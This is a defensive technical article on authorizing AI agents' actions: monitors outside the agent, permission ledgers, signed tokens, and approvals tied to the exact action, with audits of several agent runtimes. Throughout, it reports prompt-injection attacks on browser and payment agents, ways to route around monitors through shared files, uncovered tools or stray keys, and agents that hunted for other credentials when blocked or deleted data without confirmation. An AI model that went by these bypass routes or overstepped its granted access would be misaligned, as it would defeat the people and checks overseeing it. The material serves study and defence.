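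AgentBouncer does not satisfy the design rule, however, because its arbiter reads the agent's stated reason, which may rest on a mistaken belief. Joos and Pradel also tested removing the arbiter and denying everything outside the 60 records. No attack succeeded, but the agent could not save changes to source code and solved only 8.24% of its tasks. A fixed profile could work for an agent with a narrow, known job. All the harmful actions in these tests came from attackers, so the results don't show how often the arbiter would catch the agent's own mistakes.

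The boundary can also lie outside the agent's machine. Hempel and colleagues run their monitor on the host of the agent's virtual machine. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses Linux network controls to let a tool connect only to the address of the checking program. These controls block direct network requests, but they don't stop a tool from changing a shared file that another program acts on, or from sending messages to another program on the same machine. If a scheduled job deletes every volume listed in a shared file, the agent can delete vol-17 by adding it to that file.

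### A check at the service

The storage service already has the data needed to save vol-17, since it records which machines are using each volume. It also receives every deletion request, whichever program sent it. The request alone does not show what the user wanted the agent to do.

Hossen (2026) gave a service that information in *The Agent Clicks Approve*. The tests used browser agents, which work in a browser where the user is already signed in, so the service treats the agents' requests as the user's own. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but a planted note led the agent to approve another program's access to the user's account. In the other, the user delegated some setup work, and the page supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing data. Hossen compares the agent to Hardy's compiler because its authority came from the user's session, while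 the content of a page determined how it used that authority.

Without a defense, the unauthorized action completed in all 73 attack runs, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Hossen then instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize access and that text on web pages could not. The action still completed in 7 of 10 consent attacks. When the pages labeled the parties' roles and used standard permission wording, it completed in only 1 of 10. A builder who tests an instruction on pages labeled this way may therefore overestimate how well it works.

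Hossen's alternative was a gate at the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives an envelope $E$, the set of access grants or addresses that the user's task names. For an access request from program $c$ to account $a$, the main test is

$$\text{accept}(c, a) \iff (c, a) \in E$$

A request for a summary names no program or account, so its envelope $E$ is empty. Nothing the agent reads or writes later can add to it.

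With the gate, the agent still sent the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected each one. The agent often retried, bringing the total to 103 rejected requests. The action completed in all 73 runs where the user's task named it. When the task named one account and the page asked for access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 requested the wrong account in 5 of 5 runs, and the service rejected all of them.

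The gate did not correct the agents' beliefs. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks it stopped, the agent's final report told the user to approve the access. A user who followed this advice would press the approval button personally, and the service would receive a genuine approval. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user.

These results assume a correct envelope. Hossen's program that derives the envelope from the task recognizes only the two forms of request used in the tests and returns an empty envelope for anything else. A real service would also need to identify sessions operated by an agent and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages cannot influence. A company that runs agents on its own applications can arrange both, but it has less control over an outside service. Any other page or interface that grants the same access needs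 the same gate.

### Why credentials decide the matter

Whether a monitor can be bypassed depends on which keys the agent can get. Let $K$ be the set of keys within the agent's reach, and let $A(k)$ be the effects that services will carry out for anyone who presents key $k$, without consulting the monitor. In state $s$, the agent can cause the effects

$$R(s) = \{u : P(u, s)\} \cup \bigcup_{k \in K} A(k)$$

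The monitor limits the agent only if the second part adds nothing to the first. For the storage agent, the second part adds the deletion of every volume in the account, because the storage service accepts the agent's key for all of them. $K$ also includes keys that nobody meant to give the agent, such as one in a configuration file it can read, because agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI looked for other credentials when they ran into an obstacle.

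A builder can take keys out of $K$ by letting only the monitor hold them. The agent then asks the monitor to delete something, and the monitor checks the request before using its key. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies this to cloud infrastructure by making every route for changing the infrastructure reject all credentials except the broker's. The agent can still write its cleanup script, but the storage service refuses the script's requests. The builder does not have to foresee every route the agent might try, as long as the key stays out of the agent's files, logs and memory. A flaw in the monitor can still expose everything its key controls.

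If an agent must hold a key, the builder can make the key expire quickly. In an example from Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, an agent receives an email key for one task and still has it during the next, which involves no email. Making the key expire after ten minutes would reduce the risk of the agent misusing it in the second task. But expiry gives no protection while a key is still valid, and an agent needs only a moment to delete vol-17.

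The builder can also shrink $A(k)$ by limiting a key to one environment and a few operations. The company could keep test volumes in a separate account and give the agent a key for that account alone. This would protect vol-17 only if the team that reused it had moved it to the production account, so the company would have to ban customer data from the test account. The company could also issue a key that permits listing volumes and taking snapshots but not deleting anything. Hossen cites an experiment in which Hagverdiyev submitted the same agent action under broad and narrow credentials and found that the scope of the credential determined whether the action went through.

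### What a valid token leaves open

A narrow permission can still allow the wrong action. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measured how often this happened with a monitor that checked file deletions.

The title refers to letting a model decide which instructions in its context carry authority. Leong found that the model's decision depended heavily on wording. GPT-5.5 never deleted files when a request made conspicuous claims of authority, but deleted them in 84.0% of trials when a calm request made no such claim. Across 29 model endpoints and 50 varied prompts, the average failure rate was 1.21% under the rule set in advance, which counted only deletions that named the protected folder, and 20.2% if any deletion counted.

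Leong's monitor has two checks outside the model. The first admits a memory record to the agent's context only if it has a valid signature, made with a secret key that attackers do not have. This check rejected all 750 invalid records, which were forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned. The code rejects such records by construction, and no model took part in these trials, so the result confirms that the program works as written but doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

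The second check compares each deletion with a token, a signed permission that covers one folder. The agent's software issues the token before the model starts and never shows it to the model. Leong recorded 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder in tests with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the monitor denied all of them. In 34 of these attempts, the path went through a link inside the folder that pointed outside it. The monitor worked out where each link led before checking the deletion, whereas a check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34.

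In another 42 trials, a record with a valid signature contained a planted request to delete something inside the permitted folder. The agent carried out such a deletion in 31 of them. The signature showed which program had supplied the record, and the token showed that the agent was allowed to delete files in that folder. Neither showed that anyone entitled to decide wanted those particular files deleted. In the design rule's terms, *Granted* was true and there was no check for *Approved*. Stronger signatures or better-protected keys would not have stopped these deletions, because the monitor applied its policy correctly.

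Hossen's gate left less room for this because its envelope named one program and one account, while Leong's token covered a whole folder. A builder can narrow a token to a single exact action, but someone then has to specify each action in advance.

Leong did not test stolen tokens, a stolen signing key, or files that change between the check and the deletion. Three of the model's calls named a code-execution tool that the monitor did not cover. The test environment ran nothing in response, but in a real deployment such a tool could let the agent bypass the token.

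### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft (2026) released its Agent Governance Toolkit as a public preview in April 2026. The free, open-source software adds checks to existing agents. It can sit between an agent and its MCP tool servers, where fixed rules allow each call, deny it or require approval. In Microsoft's own test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, agents given only written safety instructions violated policy at a rate of 26.67%.

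*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, gives an example policy that requires two approvals within 30 minutes for any deletion or any write to production. The toolkit also assigns agents to privilege levels according to a trust score, which falls when they violate policy. At the highest level, an agent has full system access and can modify policies. This conflicts with the rule that an agent must not control its own checks, however well it has behaved. Deployers can redefine the levels, and those who follow this rule should remove the power to modify policies.

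The toolkit's position depends on how the deployer installs it. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a competing design, objects that the core policy engine is a library in the agent's own process, where other code can change the rules or skip the check. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit is application software and does not isolate the agent at the operating-system level, and recommends adding containers, network restrictions and access controls. The engine can also run in a separate container beside the agent, as mosiddi describes. This prevents the agent's code from reaching the rules, but the deployer still has to block the agent's direct access to tools and services.

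If nobody loads any policies, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit allows every action, and its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a tool registered under an unexpected name can bypass rules that refer to tools by name. Strict mode prevents both problems by denying any action that no rule allows. The toolkit also denies an action if an error occurs while it evaluates the rules.

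Correct rules still leave other gaps. The toolkit does not track which keys an agent holds or revoke them when a task ends. As of April 2026, it also evaluated each call separately, so an agent allowed to read the customer database and to post messages could publish the customer list in two permitted calls.

In June 2026 Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification, a common format for policies that apply at eight points in an agent's run, including before and after each tool call. According to Microsoft, the software that runs the agent supplies all the session information the policy uses, such as earlier tool calls and whether someone has approved the action. That software also carries out the policy's decision. If it takes the approval status from the agent's notes, the chat remark about vol-17 will count as an approval.

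## Keeping permissions in a record the agent cannot write

The condition *Granted* in the design rule needs a record that only entitled people and their systems can change, however well the builder places the monitor. An agent that runs for weeks usually has a memory that resembles such a record, but a language model writes it by summarizing past events, including permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. It warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually without any mechanism detecting the lapse.

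### Replaying a ledger

A permission ledger is a list of events that changed someone's permissions. An event can create, narrow, revoke or replace a grant. To work out what is allowed now, a program starts with no permissions and applies the events in order, skipping any whose author had no right to make the change. Programmers call this replaying the ledger.

Cerruti and colleagues built such a ledger into EAL-BENCH, the benchmark behind their memory experiments. The catering permission that a model wrongly widened has three events in its history:

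| Event | Author | Permission after the event |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer may order lunches and coffee from TableWorks, up to $6,000 | Approver | Lunches and coffee, up to $6,000 |
| The buyer may now order only lunches | Approver | Lunches, up to $6,000 |
| TableWorks appears under "lunches and reception refreshments" | Purchasing system | Lunches, up to $6,000 |

The program skips the third event, so the ledger refuses a $6,000 order for reception refreshments and allows a $6,000 order for lunches. If $e_1, \dots, e_t$ are the events so far and $R$ is the replay program, then

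$$\text{Granted}(u, s) \iff \text{some grant in } R(e_1, \dots, e_t) \text{ covers every part of } u$$

A single grant has to cover the whole action. In the benchmark's cybersecurity cases, for example, a responder cannot combine one grant that names the right server with another that names the right repair. The record doesn't need a separate event when a grant expires, because the program can compare the grant's end date with the clock each time the agent acts.

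A grant must contain enough information for this comparison. *AIRGuard* records who issued the authority, who holds it, which targets and kinds of action it covers, and how long it lasts. It also sets a default response to anything the grant does not cover. The issuer must be a trusted source, so a grant is invalid if its issuer field came from a web page or a tool's output.

### A memory in place of the ledger

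EAL-BENCH hides the ledger from the agents and uses it only for scoring. One model, the writer, reads an organization's messages and maintains a memory of who may do what. Another model, the executor, receives this memory and a new request, but not the messages, and decides whether to act. The requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as lunches instead of refreshments, so that only one is authorized. Seven models served as writers and two as executors, across 36 cases from procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Neither executor had made a mistake when given a correct memory.

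When the writers read the whole history at once and produced structured records, executors carried out only 0.8% of unauthorized requests. This rose to 23.5% when the writers instead updated the records one block of messages at a time, with finance the worst domain at 45.9%.

Repairing the faulty memories cut unauthorized actions from nearly all of 390 trials to one. Swapping one executor for the other changed the overall rates by less than a percentage point.

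The false permissions had two main causes. The first, which explained most of those in procurement and finance, was that writers misread restatements, which are messages that repeat or imply a permission without having the authority to change it. In one case, a grant covered computing and storage up to $9,500. Two system messages then reported that a data migration had imported an older figure of $18,000. The writer raised the limit to $18,000, and the executor placed two orders outside the real grant. Cerruti and colleagues also generated procurement histories that differed only in the number of restatements. The memory allowed 0.5% of unauthorized requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four.

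In cybersecurity, the usual cause was a failed update. A duty officer would replace the whole list of permissions, and the writer would try to save the new list. If the memory software rejected it twice for being malformed or too long, the old list stayed in force. In one run, the writer planned the right change but failed twice to save it, and the executor then patched a server that the officer had withdrawn permission to patch. The email agent that deleted over two hundred messages in February 2026 had also lost an instruction, because its software dropped the owner's request to confirm first when it condensed the agent's context.

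The writer can also turn entries in an agent's own activity log into permissions. In another experiment, the executor correctly referred an unauthorized $5,700 coffee order to a person, and the log recorded the referral. The writer read that entry and created an active permission for the order. Over three rounds, writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log, compared with 4 when the log entries had no content. The share of authorized requests that executors carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the comparison runs, and the share of unauthorized requests they carried out was 2.7 points higher.

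### What it costs to repair the memory

Cerruti and colleagues tested several ways to make structured memories more reliable:

| Defense | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Source filtering | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
| Event-based memory | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| Instruction to record only what an authorized approver granted | 23.5% → 15.0% | 93.1% → 89.1% |
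| Rebuilding from the full history every three blocks | 23.5% → 4.9% | 93.1% → 95.2% |

Source filtering deletes a permission record unless every message it cites comes from someone entitled to grant permissions. It removes many valid grants, because writers often cite a colleague's message alongside the approver's. In procurement, executors carried out only 12.8% of legitimate requests. The filter also keeps a revoked permission if the record cites the approver who originally granted it.

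With event-based memory, the writer extracts only what changed in each block, and ordinary code replays the changes. When the researchers gave the code correct events, it reproduced the true permissions exactly, so the remaining errors came from the events the writer extracted. A missed grant blocked legitimate work, while a missed revocation left an old permission active.

In finance, where restatements were the problem, the instruction cut unauthorized actions from 45.9% to 11.8%. In cybersecurity it nearly doubled them, from 10.5% to 20.4%, because more of the writers' updates failed, and Cerruti and colleagues could not explain why more failed.

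Rebuilding gave the best results, but the writers had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit also depended on timing. In one set of procurement cases, 2.5% of unauthorized requests got through when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, compared with 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. A deployed agent cannot know when the last misleading message has arrived. Giving executors the full history and no memory is also unsafe, since they then carried out 33.6% of unauthorized requests in cybersecurity and 13.0% in finance.

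The cases were synthetic, so these rates don't predict how often a real company's agent would go wrong. The repair experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only the memory. It supports keeping the replay code and removing the model that supplies its input. When an approver narrows the catering grant, the approval system can write that event directly to the ledger. The agent may keep its own summary for planning its work, as long as the monitor never reads it.

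### Writing and enforcing the rules

A monitor also needs a precise language for writing its rules, and code that applies them correctly. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) provides both. In its main example, an agent has to extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address and email her those fields once. A document might contain planted instructions to send the whole report, use another address or send the email again.

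The application installs its rules before the agent starts. The rules require the email's body to be public and to come from Sanitize, a function that keeps only approved fields. The recipient must match the address that one designated directory lookup returned. The agent refers to stored values by handles. The monitor retrieves the value behind each handle and checks where it came from, so an agent that mistakes the private report for the public summary still can't send the report.

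Each permission names an action $\alpha_k$, a set of permitted resources $\mathcal{R}_k$, the permitted argument names $K_k$, a condition $\chi_k$ on the arguments' values, and a number of uses. It matches an action $\alpha$ on resource $r$ with arguments $x$ when

$$\alpha = \alpha_k \,\wedge\, r \in \mathcal{R}_k \,\wedge\, \text{names}(x) \subseteq K_k \,\wedge\, \chi_k(x)$$

The monitor checks each call against two lists of permissions, one for what the user permits and one for what the application permits anyone to do. It goes through each list in order and deducts one use from the first matching permission that has any left. It refuses the call unless both lists have such a permission. The monitor deducts the use before the tool runs, and a failed attempt still counts. An agent that wrongly believes its email never went out therefore cannot send it a second time.

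Because permissions run out, editing them can have surprising results. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a task that should delete A and B once each:

| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| B once; A once | Both go through | Second refused |
| A or B once; A once | B refused | Both go through |
| B once; A once; A once | Both go through | Both go through |

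Widening the first permission, as in the second row, allows a forbidden task but also breaks a legitimate one, because deleting A now uses up the first permission and leaves none for B. Agenra includes a checker for such edits. Of 51 test revisions, it certified all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence of calls working and none of the 30 that broke one. Certification doesn't establish that an edit is safe. For example, raising the report's limit from one email to two breaks no legitimate sequence, but it allows a second email.

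Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of the monitor in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The proofs cover the functions that run in deployment. They show, for example, that every call the monitor admits had room on both lists, and that the permitted address came from the designated lookup. They don't cover the tools or the Python code that translates the rules and passes calls to the core.

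The application's developers must still correctly specify what effects each tool has, which sources are confidential, which lookup to trust, and who can issue approvals. In one test, a tool performed more deletions than the developers had declared, and the monitor let an undeclared deletion through. If the directory returns a wrong address for Alice, the monitor will enforce that address. The agent must also be unable to run its own code inside the application's Python process, because Agenra does not isolate its interface from such code.

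Agenra's example shows how easily a policy can omit a necessary rule. The first version of the report policy required the email body to be public but did not say where it had to come from, so the agent could have sent Alice unrelated public text. In trials with live agents, five proposed emails would have passed for this reason. Shivakumar and colleagues then added the rule about Sanitize. The revised policy still allows the agent to run Sanitize on an attacker's text and send the result, and preventing that requires another rule.

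The same trials tested fixed attacks under the first policy. Without a guard, an agent using the model Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs. With Agenra, or with a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand for this task, it never sent the report. Blocking the leak did not help the agent complete its real task, which it did in only 5 of 20 runs under every condition. In tests with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so these trials show no security benefit.

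### Taking arguments from trusted records

Sometimes nobody can write the full permission in advance because a detail arrives during the task. *Trident* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to handle a caterer's email and pay the invoice. The email contains a planted line saying the caterer's bank details have changed. The agent cannot know which vendor to pay until it has processed the email, but the email should not determine the account number.

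Trident addresses this with a permission that leaves the account to be filled in later. Before the agent opens the email, the rules allow one payment of at most $5,000 to account $\theta$, where $\theta$ must come from the company's vendor records. The email can influence which vendor the agent looks up, but the monitor fills in $\theta$ from that vendor's record and refuses a payment to a different account given in the email. No trusted record contains the invoice amount, so the rules can only cap the payment.

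The system uses three language models. One, the planner, chooses actions without access to the email's text. A second reads the email but has no permissions, and gives the planner answers from fixed sets, such as which of three known vendors sent it. A third writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the tool definitions and an administrator's root policy, which limits every task. It never receives the email, the planner's proposals or the monitor's refusals, so none of them can influence the rules.

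An earlier defense, Progent, shows why this last restriction is useful. Progent also has a model write the rules, but the model updates them after reading tool results. In tests with no defense, 12.9% to 68.1% of the attacks succeeded. With Progent, attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model, when users approved every update. With Trident, they succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs when the user approved every request, and in none when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

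Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack. It cost $0.10 to $0.24 per task, compared with at most about $0.05 for an undefended agent. In a separate benchmark, one of 909 attacks succeeded with one of the models because the administrator's policy let the agent visit any web page without approval during any task.

These tests measured resistance to attackers, but one of Trident's rules can let the agent's own mistakes through. If a call falls outside the task's rules but within the root policy, the monitor asks the user, unless all the inputs are trusted, in which case it approves the call without asking. Suppose the planner wrongly concludes that it should pay a vendor twice, using an account and an amount from trusted sources. The monitor would approve the second payment unless the root policy forbids it. Trusted inputs show that no attacker chose the details, but the action can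 still be a mistake. In 27 of the 48 failed runs that the researchers read, the planner had chosen the wrong record, value or tool.

### Approvals that come through another agent

Many systems divide a task among several agents, and information about what the user permitted can get lost between them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which one agent summarizes the user's request, and a second receives part of the summary and calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can verify which program is calling but not what the user authorized.

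Suppose the storage company has a coordinating agent that tells a cleanup agent, "The engineer approved deleting vol-17." This report may be wrong because the coordinator may have misread the chat thread, and a signature on the message would prove only that the coordinator sent it. The cleanup agent's monitor should look for the engineer's decision in the approval record and refuse the deletion if there is none. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such a check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry.

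Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats relayed approvals the same way. When an agent without the authority to approve something relays an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that approval was given. The constitution also says that the authority to approve cannot expand as it passes down a chain of agents, and that Claude should check consequential approvals against other information. Even an agent that follows this guidance needs a reliable record to check.

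An agent may also pass on part of its own permission. *DelegateGuard* (2026) lets it do so only if the new grant $G_c$ is no broader than the parent grant $G_p$ in any respect:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{purpose}(G_c) &\preceq \text{purpose}(G_p) \\
\text{data}(G_c) &\subseteq \text{data}(G_p) \\
\text{operations}(G_c) &\subseteq \text{operations}(G_p) \\
\text{destinations}(G_c) &\subseteq \text{destinations}(G_p) \\
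\text{depth}(G_c) &< \text{depth}(G_p)
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means "the same as or narrower than", and depth is the number of further times agents may pass the permission on. For example, an agent that may summarize confidential contracts for internal use can let another agent format the summary. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses to create the grant. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes further options, including delegations that are valid only if several people authorize them.

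Revocation is harder when permissions can be delegated. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export before the organization revokes the permission it gave the agent's manager. The export must not go ahead if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may if the organization had also granted the agent permission separately. Before the revocation, a list of current permissions looks the same in both cases.

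The ledger therefore has to record which grant each permission depends on. Choi and colleagues proved that, with $N$ people and agents below the organization, at least $2^{N(N-1)/2}$ arrangements of grants can produce the same current access but lead to different decisions after some future change. For ten people and agents, that is about 35 trillion arrangements. A ledger needs only 45 bits to distinguish them, but a short summary can easily omit the one grant that matters. Four models that worked from short extracts of the history each answered at most 2 of 16 pairs of such cases correctly. When they also received the ledger's decision, they each answered 15 or 16 correctly. An agent should therefore query the ledger to check its permissions rather than infer them from its context.

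The builder must also decide what happens to permissions further down the chain when one is revoked. The system can delete every grant that no longer has a valid source, or keep these grants inactive and restore them if the manager regains access. Deleting them is safer, because otherwise an agent whose task ended months ago could regain its permission without anyone deciding that it should. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of grants remains valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that proposals for delegation between agents are still early and come from few sources.

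### Turning a person's words into a grant

A ledger reproduces every grant recorded in it, including wrong ones. Some person or program therefore has to recognize that the engineer's chat remark about vol-17 is not a grant, and to decide whether any other instruction given in ordinary language is one.

The event-based memory in EAL-BENCH comes closest to measuring how well models do this, because the writer's only task was to turn messages into permission changes. In about 12,800 comparisons of the writers' output with the true events, the writers missed 2,959 changes and got the scope of another 343 wrong. The messages were easier than most workplace conversation, because only one kind of authority was recognized and the changes were unusually explicit.

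Agenra leaves this step to the application. It stores a fingerprint of the structured request for later audits, but this doesn't show that the request matches what the user meant. Trident's third model translates the user's request into rules, and a checker confirms that they stay within the root policy. A mistranslation can therefore allow more than the user intended, but only up to the administrator's limits. If the user later wants to extend the rules, the model drafts an amendment, the checker tests it, and the user has to confirm it. The amendment expires when the task ends.

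The storage company can avoid much of the translation by letting engineers create grants with a form that has fields for the agent, the volumes, the permitted action and an end date. If it wants to accept requests in ordinary language, it can follow Trident's procedure for amendments. Ordinary code should then generate text directly from the stored grant for the engineer to confirm, as with descriptions for approvers.

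Mistakes in the two directions also have different consequences. A wrongly recorded revocation causes a benign block, where the system refuses an action that would have been authorized and safe, while a missed revocation leaves the agent with a permission that someone meant to withdraw. A company can therefore reasonably act on an ambiguous message that seems to withdraw a permission, and ask for confirmation afterwards, while requiring an explicit record before it creates or widens a permission.

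Even a grant that everyone has read can be unclear. For example, "may delete unused test volumes" leaves open whether vol-18 counts as unused. The company could list the volumes by name, but then someone would have to issue a new grant for every cleanup. Or it could keep the broad grant and require a separate approval for each deletion, which takes more of the engineers' time.

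## Tying an approval to the exact action

A separate approval for each deletion protects the customer orders only if the engineer's answer determines what the storage service deletes. Suppose the operations agent asks in a chat, "Shall I finish the cleanup?", and the engineer answers "yes". The answer doesn't identify any volumes, so the agent decides which ones it covers. If the agent wrongly believes that vol-17 is a test volume, it will treat the "yes" as permission to delete vol-17.

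Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval. Even a fully compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must commit to exactly the action that runs. The second condition is effect binding, which means tying an approval to the exact action and arguments that the system will execute. They cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval during a run. Many common forms meet only one of the two conditions, or neither:

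- A "yes" in the agent's own chat can come from anyone who can write there. In a red-team study that they cite, an agent twice asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.
- A button on the user's phone is out of the agent's reach, but if the agent writes the text beside it, the user approves a description.
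- A one-time code contains no information about the action, so it works for any action the agent attaches it to.
- An approval of a whole run or session covers whatever the agent does in it.

### Two older ideas

European payment law has for years required a customer's approval to be tied to a specific payment. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a customer who pays online normally has to prove their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, which produces an authentication code. A rule called dynamic linking requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to accept the code only for that amount and payee. The bank may also accept each code only once.

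The second idea, "what you see is what you sign", comes from work on digital signatures. A signature shows consent only if the signer saw what it covers, and someone who controls the display and benefits from a mismatch can show the signer one thing and have them sign another. The usual remedy is a trusted path, which carries information from trusted code to the signer without letting the untrusted party alter it. With agents, the untrusted party often runs the chat window or terminal that displays the approval request. Moving the signature to a phone does not fix this by itself, because the phone's signing hardware signs a number without displaying what it stands for.

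Dynamic linking covers two fields, which is enough for a bank transfer. An agent's action can have many more, and any of them may cause harm. An email has a subject, a body, attachments and several kinds of recipient. A deletion may have an option that also removes the backups.

### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues break their two conditions down into seven properties. The last column applies each of them to the storage company.

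| Property | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer, cover up or replay the approval | The agent answers its own question |
| Effect binding | Only the action that the user signed can run | The engineer approves deleting vol-18, and the agent deletes vol-17 |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and causes at most one execution | Last winter's approval of deleting vol-17 still works today |
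| Trusted rendering | Trusted code produces what the approver sees from the call itself, and different actions look different | The engineer sees only "remove unused test volume" |
| Non-repudiation | A third party can verify that the user's device signed this action | After a loss, nobody can prove which deletion the engineer approved |
| Scope integrity | A reusable approval covers only actions that match every approved argument, except fields it frees within a stated limit | Permission to copy one volume spreads to others |
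| Flood resistance | The agent cannot win approval by sending many requests | The engineer refuses nine requests and accepts the tenth |

An approval with all seven properties can still be a mistake, because a person may approve a harmful action even when the screen describes it accurately.

### A deletion, step by step

To test the properties, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up). They describe it as deliberately conventional because others had already specified or built most of its parts. Suppose the storage company installs such a gateway, and the agent asks to delete vol-18, an idle test volume, while keeping its snapshots. The agent has a token that lets it send requests to the gateway, but it has no key to the storage service.

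The gateway first puts the call in a standard form. Programs can write the same call with its fields in a different order or with a different path to the same file, and the gateway has to recognize all of these as one action. It sorts the fields, works out where paths lead, and refuses any argument that the tool's definition does not include. Simplified, the result is:

`{"class":"delete","keep_snapshots":true,"tool":"delete_volume","volume":"vol-18"}`

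The full version also records the user, the agent, the session and the time the request expires. It leaves out the agent's explanation, such as "part of the agreed cleanup". In the design rule's terms, it keeps the part of the request that specifies the effect, $e$, and drops the claims, $c$.

Next, the gateway computes a digest $h(e)$, a 256-bit number derived from this text. Changing a single character changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. If the company's policy requires approval for deletions, the gateway stores the action and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.

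The engineer then opens the request on a phone. The gateway renders a card from the stored action, so its title shows the deletion of vol-18 and the option to keep the snapshots appears below. Kodathala and colleagues added rules to stop an agent from manipulating the card through the arguments it chooses. The card makes hidden characters visible, lists every recipient or other target in its title, and keeps argument names apart from its own labels. The agent's explanation sits in a closed box marked as untrusted.

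If the engineer approves, the phone signs with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device. The signature covers

$$c^* = H(h(e),\ id,\ n,\ g)$$

where $H$ is the digest function, $id$ identifies the request, $n$ is a random number used only once, and $g$ is empty unless the engineer also grants a reusable approval. The agent never sees the card or handles the signature.

Finally, the agent returns with the identifier. In one indivisible step, the gateway marks the approval as used, and it then executes the action it stored earlier. It doesn't execute whatever the agent sends the second time. The condition *Approved* from the design rule therefore becomes

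$$\text{Approved}(e, s) \iff \exists\, a \in s:\ h(e) = h_a \,\wedge\, \text{now} < \text{expiry}_a \,\wedge\, a \text{ is unused}$$

where $a$ is a signed approval in the authoritative record and $h_a$ is the digest it covers. Lecture slides from UT Austin implement the same three tests in three lines of code, with an expiry time of fifteen minutes.

Here is how the gateway would treat several requests that the agent might make with the approval for vol-18:

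| Request | Digest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delete vol-18, keep snapshots | Matches | Runs |
| The same request a second time | Matches, but the approval is used | Refused |
| Delete vol-17, keep snapshots | Differs | Refused |
| Delete vol-18 and its snapshots | Differs | Refused |

The agent may believe that the engineer's approval covers vol-17 or that the snapshots are part of the cleanup, but neither belief affects the comparison of digests.

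Effect binding doesn't help if the agent asks for the wrong thing. If the agent mistakes vol-17 for a test volume and requests its deletion, the card will correctly name vol-17, and an engineer who makes the same mistake may approve. The gateway can reduce this risk by looking up facts about the target, such as which services use the volume, and adding them to the card so the engineer can spot the mistake. Those facts can change between the approval and the deletion, so the system has to check them again when it acts.

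ASU takes about 3.5 milliseconds to register a request and 3.4 to verify a signature, not counting network delays. Most of the delay comes from the engineer reading the card.

Kodathala and colleagues also modeled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. Tamarin proved that nothing runs under an approval unless the user approved that same effect. The proof assumes that the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, that only the user can register the first passkey for their account, and that the web page accurately displays the card, since the phone cannot show what it signs. Tamarin found an attack when any one of these assumptions was dropped, so a builder has to secure all three. ASU protects registration with a one-time token sent to the user by a separate route, but no software can guarantee that the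 user reads the card.

### What current agent software does

Most developers add approvals through a runtime, the software that runs an agent's cycle of model calls and tool calls. Typically, as in Microsoft's agent framework, the developer marks a tool as requiring approval. When the agent calls that tool, the run pauses, and the program that started the agent collects the user's answer and passes it back in a new run. The action that runs may differ from the one the user approved, depending on what the runtime saves between the two runs and who can alter it.

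Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They ran tests on nine with a stand-in for the model, and reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They could measure effect binding in eight cases:

| Runtime | Can the action change after approval? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK; MCP's Python kit; AutoGen's approval of code | No |
| Google ADK | Yes, by someone who can write to its stored sessions |
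| LangGraph; Agno | Yes, by someone who can change the saved run before it resumes |
| Pydantic AI | Yes, by whoever supplies the message history |
| CrewAI's check before tool calls | Yes, by another check that runs later (low severity) |

The audit counts the last four as failures and Google ADK as a partial pass. Arun Kumar had already reported the problem in Agno for versions up to 3.0.9, and the audit reproduced it in 3.1.3, then the latest release.

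Replay was another weakness. In five cases, a used approval worked again after someone restored an earlier saved state of the run. Even without an attacker, a company could restore a crashed agent from a saved state, and the agent could then reuse the approval to repeat a payment.

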